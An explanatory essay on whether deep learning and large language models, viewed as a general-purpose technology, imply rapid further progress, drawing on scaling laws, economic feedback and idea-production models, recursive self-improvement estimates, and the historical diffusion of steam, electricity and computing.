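# Deep learning and large language models as a general-purpose technology: does it mean rapid further progress?

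## What the claim says

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software does. Most recent advances in artificial intelligence rely on it, including the large language models that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Economists call inventions such as the steam engine and electric power "general-purpose technologies" because they spread into most of an economy and kept improving for decades. Some forecasters argue that deep learning is also a general-purpose technology, since it is one flexible method that works on almost any task and gets better as developers build larger models. They conclude that everyone should expect rapid further progress. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "progress" means.

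### Deep learning, language models and scaling

A deep learning program is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple calculating units in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the network makes a guess about an example, and an algorithm measures how wrong the guess was and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be a little better. After enough rounds, the layers pick out useful patterns that nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces.

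For a long time, engineers used this method mainly to build networks that each did one job. A team that wanted a translation program trained a network on millions of translated sentences, and that network could only translate. Sorting customer complaints took another data set and another network. With a large language model, developers do most of the work before anyone has a particular task in mind. They first train a single network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (pre-training). Then they train it further on smaller sets of examples and reward good answers, so that it follows instructions (post-training). After that, anyone can use the same model for a new task by describing it in ordinary words. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) lists translation, classification, creative writing and code generation as jobs that used to require separate models,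 each built by expert engineers with data from one field.

"One method, many tasks" can mean that the same method, deep learning, works in many fields, or that a single trained model does many tasks. Engineers have applied deep learning to images, robots and the shapes of proteins, often training a new model each time. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structure of biological molecules but cannot write a letter. Large language models are a stronger case, because one set of weights can write a letter, write a computer program and summarize a contract. The success of deep learning in a new field is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how many kinds of task any single model will be able to do.

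The word "large" refers to the number of parameters. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million of them in 2018 and GPT-3, two years later, had as many as 175 billion, a comparison that Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) make in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Growth of this sort is scaling: improving a model by adding parameters, data or computing power while leaving the method much as it was. If developers raise all three in the right proportions, the model's error at predicting text falls smoothly along what mathematicians call a power law, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. For the family of models that includes GPT-3 it is

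L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the prediction error and C is the computing power spent on training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, worked through the numbers in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of about 1.73. A model with a thousand times more would get down to about 1.24. A thousandfold increase, in other words, buys a reduction of a little over a quarter, so the improvement is regular but it is also very expensive. And the formula covers only the error. Branwen asked what new abilities such a drop would bring, and his answer was "I don't know."

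Larger models are also no longer the only source of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power used while a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Someone who says that AI improves "with scale" may now mean any of these.

### General-purpose technologies, and the other GPT

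The economists' term comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1992), who proposed in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that a few key technologies appear to drive whole eras of growth. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, gives the definition in three parts. A general-purpose technology is

1. widely used,
2. capable of ongoing technical improvement, and
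3. a source of innovation in the sectors that apply it.

The last and least obvious part is that buyers usually have to devise new products and new ways of working around a general-purpose technology to get its full value. Economists call this co-invention. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI's language models existed before it, but people reached them through code or a website for developers. ChatGPT's conversational interface opened them to everyone else.

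Eloundou and colleagues estimated that access to a language model alone would let US workers do about 15% of their tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and that software built on the models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Human raters and GPT-4 made these judgements from written descriptions of tasks, so the figures reflect what looked feasible in 2023 and do not show that anyone works faster. Still, the gap between 15% and 47% suggests how much the gains may depend on co-invention.

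The definition excludes most inventions, including some very good ones. Baily and colleagues point out that an ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, but the effect fades once everyone who wants it has it. With a general-purpose technology, improvements in the core technology keep leading to new rounds of adoption.

The abbreviation GPT has two meanings, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the names of OpenAI's models, it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer"; the transformer is the network design that nearly all current language models share. Economists were already using GPT to mean "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s. The match is a coincidence, and the title *GPTs are GPTs* puns on it. The word "general" also has two meanings. AI researchers call a system general-purpose if it can perform many different tasks, whereas the economists' test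 is whether many industries use the technology and build on it. Electric power easily passes the economists' test, even though an electric motor only turns a shaft.

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models pass this test. The position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) disputes this, using a stricter list by the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors. Among other things, that list requires a single recognisable technology and many spillover effects. The paper argues that language models are not a single technology and that it was too early to know about spillovers. The first objection seems weak, since electricity was also a bundle of generators, wires and motors. The second was reasonable in 2023, and later evidence can settle it. Bresnahan himself argues in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) that the early commercial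 uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI will need some further innovations before it becomes a general-purpose technology across many sectors.

The category is loose. Lipsey and his co-authors include 24 technologies, among them the wheel and the printing press. Paul David and Gavin Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried from the length of such lists that "the concept may be getting out of hand". If the category includes the wheel, we can't infer much from membership alone about how fast a technology will progress.

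### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for expecting rapid progress goes like this:

1. One method, deep learning, serves many different tasks.
2. The method goes on working when developers enlarge it or move it to a new task.
3. Technologies like that improve fast.
4. Therefore people should expect rapid further progress.

Different evidence bears on each step. Researchers can test the breadth of the method by training networks on many kinds of tasks, and the breadth of a finished model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Training runs of increasing size, along with measurements of how fast models have improved, show whether the method keeps working at larger scales, but only up to the largest model trained so far. Forecasts about larger models are extrapolations from these results.

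The claim that general-purpose technologies improve fast is about a whole class of inventions, so no experiment on a neural network can establish it. Supporting it requires the history of steam, electricity and computing, and a theory of why such technologies would keep improving. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, attribute the improvement to feedback between the industries that produce a technology and those that use it. Patents, scientific papers and job advertisements help show whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology in the first place. The best checks on the conclusion that AI will make rapid further progress are what it has done so far in laboratories and firms, and how earlier forecasts of its progress turned out.

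The third step is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Ongoing improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, so anyone who applies the label to deep learning has already granted that it will improve, but the definition doesn't specify a rate. A technology that improved by 2% a year for a century would qualify, as would one that doubled in power every year. Concluding that deep learning will improve fast requires either some further fact about deep learning in particular or a regularity in the historical record.

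### Four meanings of "rapid progress"

Forecasters who predict rapid further progress may mean any of four things. The first is better models, which can do more or do the same for less money. The second is more use, with more people and firms taking up AI for a wider range of work. The third is faster research, in which AI helps scientists and engineers discover things sooner. Economists call a tool that does this an invention in the method of invention, and the microscope is a standard example. The fourth is larger economic effects, such as faster growth in output per worker. Each is measured differently, and one can rise rapidly while another barely changes.

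Electric power took decades to spread through American factories. Thomas Edison built his first generating stations in the early 1880s, and within a couple of years electric motors were driving machinery. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical drive, as Tim Harford recounts in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Generation became rapidly more efficient between 1910 and 1920, according to David and Wright, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Warren Devine (1983) puts the 1929 share at about 78%, 45 years after the first electric motor in a factory.

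The economic effect of electricity came last. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of this, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had jumped, which also led employers to reorganise work. But factories also had to change their layout to get the full benefit of electric motors, and many owners saw no profit in replacing plants that still ran. In 1915, power generation was therefore improving rapidly while measured manufacturing productivity was barely growing.

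*Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) describes general-purpose technologies as capable of rapid improvement but slow to reach their full impact. These claims are compatible because the core technology can improve quickly long before its full effect on the economy appears.

Two writers at opposite ends of the debate differ in the same way. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence that simple networks would grow ever more intelligent as developers trained them with more computing power. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to AI enthusiasts in general that AI is a general-purpose technology (the "GPT" of his title) and that such technologies take decades to have large economic effects.

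Branwen was writing about what models can do. Hanson asks whether AI noticeably changes GDP growth or the share of people who work, and he thinks he can judge that without following the technical details closely. Both could be right, as two people with the same views about electricity would have been in 1915. Their positions conflict only if better models shorten the wait for economic effects, for instance by doing some of the co-invention themselves, which electric motors could not do. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that, past some level of ability, language models might help build the tools that make them useful.

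## Economic theory: why such a technology might keep improving, or slow down

In a paper published in its final form in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named general-purpose technologies and modeled why they keep improving. In their model, when the firms that make the core technology improve it, invention becomes more profitable for the firms that use it, and vice versa.

### The loop between makers and users

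Computer chips are a convenient example. The loop runs like this:

1. A chip maker brings out a better chip.
2. Firms in other industries find that products which were not worth developing with the old chip would now pay, and they develop them.
3. Those products raise demand for chips, especially for chips that are better still.
4. The chip maker can therefore earn back the cost of another improvement, and the loop starts again.

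In most fields inventors make the easy improvements first, and each later one costs more. The feedback loop raises the reward for the next improvement but does not stop the cost from rising. This is what Agrawal and colleagues mean when they write that the feedback "pushes against decreasing returns to innovation". The reward may or may not rise enough to offset the higher cost.

A small example shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and far simpler than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own model. Let z be the quality of the core technology and T the level of the technology that users build on it:

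z = 1 + bT

T = 1 + dz

Each side would reach a level of 1 without help from the other. The number b measures how much the makers improve the core in response to users' progress, and d measures how much users achieve in response to a better core. Substituting one equation into the other gives z = (1 + b)/(1 − bd). If b and d are both 0.5, the core settles at a quality of 2. If both are 0.9, it settles at 10. If bd is 1 or more, quality grows without limit.

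Suppose the core starts at 1 and the two sides take turns:

| Quality of the core (z) | b = d = 0.5 | b = d = 0.9 | b = d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.98 | 5.22 | 7 |
| After 10 rounds | 2.00 | 8.91 | 21 |
| In the end | 2 | 10 | no limit |

Each round's gain is bd times the previous round's, so feedback alone does not imply endless progress, or even much progress. Anyone forecasting a young technology also has only the early rounds to go on, and these are a poor guide. After one round, the loop that will level off at 10 looks almost the same as the one that will never level off.

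### "Too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected markets to run this loop badly, with innovation that is "too little, too late". A chip maker collects only part of the value of a better chip, because its customers keep the rest. A firm that invents a new use for chips earns money from that product, but not from the better chips it encourages the chip maker to develop, which every other industry can also buy. Each firm therefore spends less on invention than would be worthwhile for the economy as a whole, which makes invention less attractive to the others. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) point out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that a lack of incentives in one industry can in this way reduce innovation across the whole system.

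The loop can also stall progress. If users expect the core technology to stagnate, they won't invent anything that depends on it, and the lack of demand then makes it stagnate. Vannuccini and Prytkova stress in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021) that the same model allows both virtuous and vicious cycles.

There is also plain ignorance. In his 2012 paper, Bresnahan considers an inventor who could create A at a cost of r and earn V from it alone. If someone else creates a matching invention B, the two together are worth an extra W, and A's inventor gets a share s of that. But the inventor may not know about B, so k stands for the estimated chance that a suitable B exists and can work with A. The expected profit is

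V − r + k × s × W

Suppose A costs 10 to invent and earns 8 alone, and combining it with B creates another 10, which the two inventors split evenly. A's inventor goes ahead only if k is above 40%. B's potential inventor may be making the same calculation about A, in which case neither invention appears even though both would have been profitable. Once somebody puts one of them on the market, k rises for the other. Bresnahan thinks this kind of ignorance was common in office automation, where computer makers rarely knew in advance what their customers might do with a new machine.

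Users can probably find out whether a language model is useful to them more easily than they could with earlier technologies. An accountant, for example, can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot helps reconcile invoices. This does not solve the problem of who gets paid.

### Tools that help people invent

The loop described so far works through products, but a technology can also make research itself more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches noticed this in 1957 while studying hybrid corn. Breeders could use a technique called double-cross hybridization to breed a new variety of corn for each locality. Griliches wrote that it "was the invention of a method of inventing".

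Cockburn and colleagues use lenses to explain why this matters. Lenses were useful in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they also let scientists see things nobody had seen before, which led to whole new fields of research. An invention in the method of invention can still be narrow, however. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how biomedical scientists work but has no obvious use in aerospace.

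Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning is unusual because it is both widely applicable and a research tool. Their example is Atomwise, a company that trained neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, then applied the same approach to pesticides. At the time, no drug found with such methods had reached the market. They do not claim to know how fast such a technology should progress, and write that the dynamics are "as yet poorly understood". *Generative AI at the crossroads* likewise finds that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. The paper describes this as encouraging for the level of productivity, but leaves open how soon the gains will arrive.

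### The equation for producing ideas

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives it in this form:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

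The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated β at 3.1 for the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015, assuming that λ is 1. At that value, each time the level of technology doubles, the same number of researchers produces growth at less than an eighth of the previous rate, because 2 to the power 3.1 is about 8.6. Technology kept advancing because research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, which could sustain technology growth of about 1.4% a year (4.3 divided by 3.1).

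On these figures, steady progress needs ever more researchers, and the supply of humans is limited. AI systems that can do research would remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which the effective number of researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade. Even with β at 3.1, technology reaches around fifty times its starting level, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. That gain requires nearly ten million times as many effective researchers, which shows how hard new ideas have become to find.

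### When AI researchers would speed growth up

In that calculation, the number of AI researchers grows at an assumed rate. A stronger argument for acceleration is that the number depends on the research itself. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, A can replace S in the equation, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). So growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

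The exponents for the whole economy, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, fail this test by a wide margin. The case for acceleration therefore depends on research yielding much more in AI software than in the average field. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual check, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. If they have, λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison and concludes that software probably passes.

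The method may be unreliable because it credits researchers with progress that may also have needed a growing supply of computing power for experiments. It also takes a ratio from a period in which the number of researchers grew gradually and applies it to one in which the number might jump. A thousand new researchers who arrive at once could spend a lot of time repeating each other's work, and some steps don't go faster with more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the loop will probably be strong, but lists long training runs among the things that could slow it.

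Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into parts that somebody could measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. Existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones directly, by making it easier or harder. They also affect it indirectly, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find new algorithms. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the indirect route is the product of its two elasticities, much as bd measured the strength of the loop in the example above. The condition for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power is

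direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capabilities × capabilities' effect on research) > 1

Below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls. In traditional industries, where only the direct effect operates, the figure is well below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From what AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so by this calculation the loop was not sustaining itself in September 2026. But the gap is not large given how rough the inputs are, and the researchers think the return has been rising.

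Cunningham and colleagues use their model to show that progress could slow down even if machines did all of AI research. This could happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if experiments ran short of chips or data. Their result contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines than people can, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

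Besides improving algorithms, better AI could design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model, along with the loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (growth that speeds up without limit) within six years.

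Other models predict less dramatic effects. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth sharply, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine existing ideas. But once automation passes a certain level, research firms choose to combine ideas that are closer together, and further automation slows the growth of knowledge.

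### Tasks that stay with people

The idea equation treats research as a single activity, but a research project consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Suppose a project has ten steps that take an hour each and have to be done one after another. If AI does five of them instantly, the project takes five hours and the team works twice as fast. If AI does nine instantly, the team works ten times as fast but no faster, because the remaining step still takes an hour.

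The economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while thousands of other parts worked. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones's observation that people now have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers became much better at a few tasks, but the remaining tasks limited how much productivity rose.

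In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to US history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their model suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

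That is far from a singularity within six years, though the two results come from economists who know each other's work and use similar equations. Davidson and colleagues include bottlenecks in their model and find that these don't overturn their result if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the tasks that only people can do now. In the ten-step project, automating the last step matters more than automating the first nine combined. Economic theory explains why the last step matters so much, but it doesn't predict when AI will be able to do it.

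The two sides may also have different kinds of progress in mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad abilities that most economically valuable work requires. A feedback loop could quickly improve the narrow abilities, and greatly raise scores on AI research tasks, with little effect on the wider economy.

### What the label can prove

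The conclusions of these models depend on the values of b and d, or of λ and β, not on whether the technology is called "general-purpose". Those values can't be inferred from the label, because calling a technology general-purpose assumes that it keeps improving but doesn't specify how fast.

Technologies are also counted as general-purpose only after they have improved a great deal. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the characteristics that could make them a general-purpose technology. They are not on the list because engineers have not managed to make them efficient enough. A survey of general-purpose technologies will therefore always find large improvements, which is weak evidence that a new candidate will improve as much.

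It also takes a long time to become clear whether a technology is general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, and people can argue about when it became one. A forecaster has to make the call early, when the technology is where the computer was in 1950, so the fair comparison is with other young technologies that experts once nominated as general-purpose. Vannuccini and Prytkova list some of these nominees, including carbon nanotubes, a technique for recombining DNA, and 3D printing. A forecaster who compared deep learning with those would be much less confident than one who compared it with steam and electricity.

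Formal theories of general-purpose technologies do not settle how fast progress will be either. Some early models predicted that a new one would cause a slowdown and then a surge in productivity, but Bekar and colleagues point out that economists had designed those models to produce that pattern. Later models imply no particular effect on growth. The two standard modern cases, electricity and information technology, also differ. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that electricity spread more broadly through the US economy, while information technology seems to have been more technically revolutionary. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, but treats whether it will speed up productivity growth, by how much and for how long as an open question.

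The term "general-purpose technology" is still useful because it implies two things that can be checked. If deep learning is such a technology, users' inventions should be raising demand for better models, and that demand should be funding those models.

### Is there one general method to improve?

Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has a general core. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he argues that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of what people learn at school or at work is specific, he says, and so is most of what gives one company an advantage over another. He expects innovation in AI to be similar and not very "lumpy", with many small steps and few large ones. As evidence, he points to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, which have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and to the distribution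 of citations across research papers, which looks the same in every field, even mathematics.

Hanson also said that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance would change his mind. He said this before GPT-3. His picture of intelligence could still be right, even though a single model that translates, writes code and summarizes contracts looks like such an example, because a trained network may well contain thousands of narrow tools. Deep learning adds a single procedure for acquiring them, so engineers no longer have to build each one by hand. The case for rapid progress depends on that procedure being general, not on each tool being general. If innovations are mostly small, a sudden leap is less likely, but progress can still be fast because a thousand small improvements in a year add up.

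The economist Scott Sumner has a different worry, that deep learning's biggest advances may come early. Writing on Econlib in November 2024, he recalled a professor who predicted around 1979 that a new approach in macroeconomics would eventually lead to much better models. Sumner thinks the main advances had already happened by then, because people in competitive fields quickly find the most useful applications of a new idea. He suspected the same of language models, since someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks knows a lot of economics and would not even double that knowledge by reading a hundred more.

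Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that this was true and that AI researchers had always known it. The returns to data and computing power have diminished from the start, at rates that the scaling laws describe, and developers planned for this. By "more data" they often meant ten times as much, while an outsider might imagine 50% more. Sumner answered that his scepticism may have been right for the wrong reason. He had also accepted that developers might find ways around a data shortage, and the shift since January 2025 towards post-training and longer computation is one such way.

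The comparison with macroeconomics also seems weak because the core of a general-purpose technology keeps changing. Each improvement makes new applications worthwhile, whereas a theory stays much the same after publication, so people use up its best applications. American factories got the most out of electric motors decades after the first motors appeared. Sumner's argument would fit deep learning much better if the models stopped improving.

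### What else has to improve

Bresnahan (2024) is concerned that better models are not enough if firms can't use them. He observes that AI's early successes came where firms did not need a digital transformation, which means rebuilding their work around software and data. Every path he sees to wider use does require one. In terms of the loop, the makers are improving the models, but most users can't respond yet.

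At an August 2024 panel, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described AI use in the US economy as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He said a couple of dozen companies had stunning applications, about 6% of firms had one that management knew about, and in the rest somebody was experimenting with a language model. Another panellist, the economist Carol Corrado, explained why success may not spread quickly. A firm can copy a competitor's algorithm almost for free, but if the results depend on the competitor's private data, the firm has to collect its own.

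Bresnahan thought, however, that AI might become far more useful if it were built into ordinary business software, as personal computers did in the 1990s once a graphical interface let anybody operate one. Language models have an advantage here because much of their knowledge comes from pre-training rather than from the data of the firm that uses them. Firms might also use them to do some of the work of digital transformation.

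Vannuccini and Prytkova think "general-purpose technology" is the wrong category for AI and propose treating it as a large technical system, a term from the study of networks such as telecommunications. An AI application needs algorithms, computing power, data and a well-defined problem to work on, and each comes from a different market that develops at its own pace. Part of their case is now outdated, because in 2021 they described neural networks as tied to the single task they perform. That was a fair description of most networks then, but it does not fit today's language models.

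Their description of the parts is still useful for forecasting. Chip making is a mature industry with a few large producers and high barriers to entry, while markets for data remain opaque. A new algorithm can spread through the field in weeks, but chip factories and power stations take longer to build. If the parts are poor substitutes for one another, the slowest will eventually limit the pace of overall progress, even while researchers keep finding better algorithms.

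## Historical cases: steam, electricity and computing

Economists' most common examples of general-purpose technologies are steam, electricity and computing. Engineers improved each of them for decades, and the economy eventually gained a lot from each. But computers improved about ten times as fast as steam engines, and the gains took between 25 and 80 years to arrive.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Older histories described it as the driving force of the Industrial Revolution, which implies that it changed the economy within a few decades. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) tests this by estimating how much steam added to British output per worker in each period up to 1910.

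His method, growth accounting, splits productivity growth into parts. Steam contributed in two ways. The first was the extra steam power that each worker had, weighted by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. The second was the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of running one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that added 0.05% a year to growth.

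Steam, including railways, added only 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution then rose to 0.20, peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and fell to 0.21. So steam had its largest effect 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

The engine itself had been improving all along. Before Watt, a steam engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. That is a fifteenfold improvement in roughly 140 years, or about 2% a year. Watt's engine alone cut coal use by more than half, but it had little effect on British productivity for sixty years.

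This was partly because water wheels were still good value. Steam caught up with water as a source of power only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. The high-pressure engine also took a long time to become practical. Engineers in Cornwall used it early in the century because coal was very expensive there, but it did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles accounted for almost half of all steam power.

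Most of the gain from steam between 1830 and 1870 came from railways rather than factory engines. At the peak, railways accounted for 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points that steam added to growth. They were a co-invention that built on the steam engine, and the first major line opened 61 years after Watt's patent.

Crafts does not count spillovers, such as factories growing larger or moving because steam made it possible. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much more important afterwards. If so, his figures understate steam's eventual effect, but that effect was still delayed.

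### Electricity

Electric motors spread through American factories faster than steam engines had spread through British ones, but for a long time owners gained little from them. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. Many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor. Others used group drive, in which several motors each turned a section of shafting for a group of machines.

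The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how this changed factories. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying things back and forth. Managers could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

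In the 1920s, factories in fifteen of seventeen major industries needed less capital per unit of output, after decades in which they had mostly needed more. Manufacturing productivity, counting both labour and capital, rose by 76% over the decade, compared with 22% for the private economy as a whole. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen industry groups. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which raises the whole loaf, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there. One would expect this pattern from a general-purpose technology. However, industrial wages also rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices in a decade, which put pressure on every industry at once.

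David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, uses arithmetic to show that a cost-cutting technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway. Electric motors passed the halfway mark in American factories around 1919, and productivity surged in the following decade.

Electricity also did not improve at a steady rate. Its price, adjusted for inflation, fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year in the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Someone judging the technology in 1902, twenty years after the first power stations, would have concluded that it was improving rather slowly. The main components of a universal supply system, including long-distance transmission, had only just come together.

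### Computing

Computers improved much faster than steam or electricity did. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, the price of electricity relative to other consumer prices fell by a factor of 10 over the twentieth century, or about 2% a year. The quality-adjusted price of computers fell by a factor of 10,000 between 1960 and the end of the 1990s, or about 21% a year. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip.

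David disputes that the difference was so large. He cites estimates that prices fell by 7.9% a year for computer services between 1987 and 1993, and by 7.0% a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. The electricity figure is hard to reconcile with Jovanovic and Rousseau's, since 7% a year for 49 years is already a 35-fold fall. But the two sides' computer figures measure different things. A machine can become twice as fast without its owner getting twice as much done, because new software uses up much of the extra speed.

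Computers improved faster than electricity did, but they did not spread faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau date each technology's start from when it reached 1% of use in the typical industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electrification levelled off in 1929, after 35 years. Information technology was still spreading when their data ended in 2003, some industries had hardly adopted it before 1985, and it made up a smaller part of the capital stock than electrical machinery had at the same age. David, using a different measure, finds nearly identical rates: the share of motors that drove individual machines and tools grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warns against reading much into the match, which may well be a coincidence.

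Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the speed of improvement may have been one cause of the delay. If computers will be a fifth cheaper next year, a firm that can manage without one has good reason to wait.

The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* that electricity had gone through a similar phase. In US figures that Crafts reproduces, information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, 0.87 in the early 1990s and 1.79 between 1996 and 2001. Even the 1974–1990 contribution is larger than steam's in any period. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people had expected so much of computers so soon.

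### Rates and delays side by side

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Watt's patent, 1769 | First central power stations, 1881–82 | Microprocessor, 1971 |
| Rate of improvement | Coal burned per unit of work fell about 2% a year (1760s to 1900s) | Price of power fell about 2% a year (1903–2000), or 7% (1899–1948) | Price of computers fell about 21% a year (1960–2000); of computer services, about 8% (1987–93) |
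| Period of largest measured effect | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001, the latest in the data |
| Productivity growth in that period | 0.38 points a year from steam | More than 5% a year in manufacturing, from all causes | 1.79 points a year from information technology |
| Delay | About 80 years | About 40 years | About 25 years |

The delays are easier to compare than the productivity figures, because the figure for electricity covers only one sector and includes the effects of other causes.

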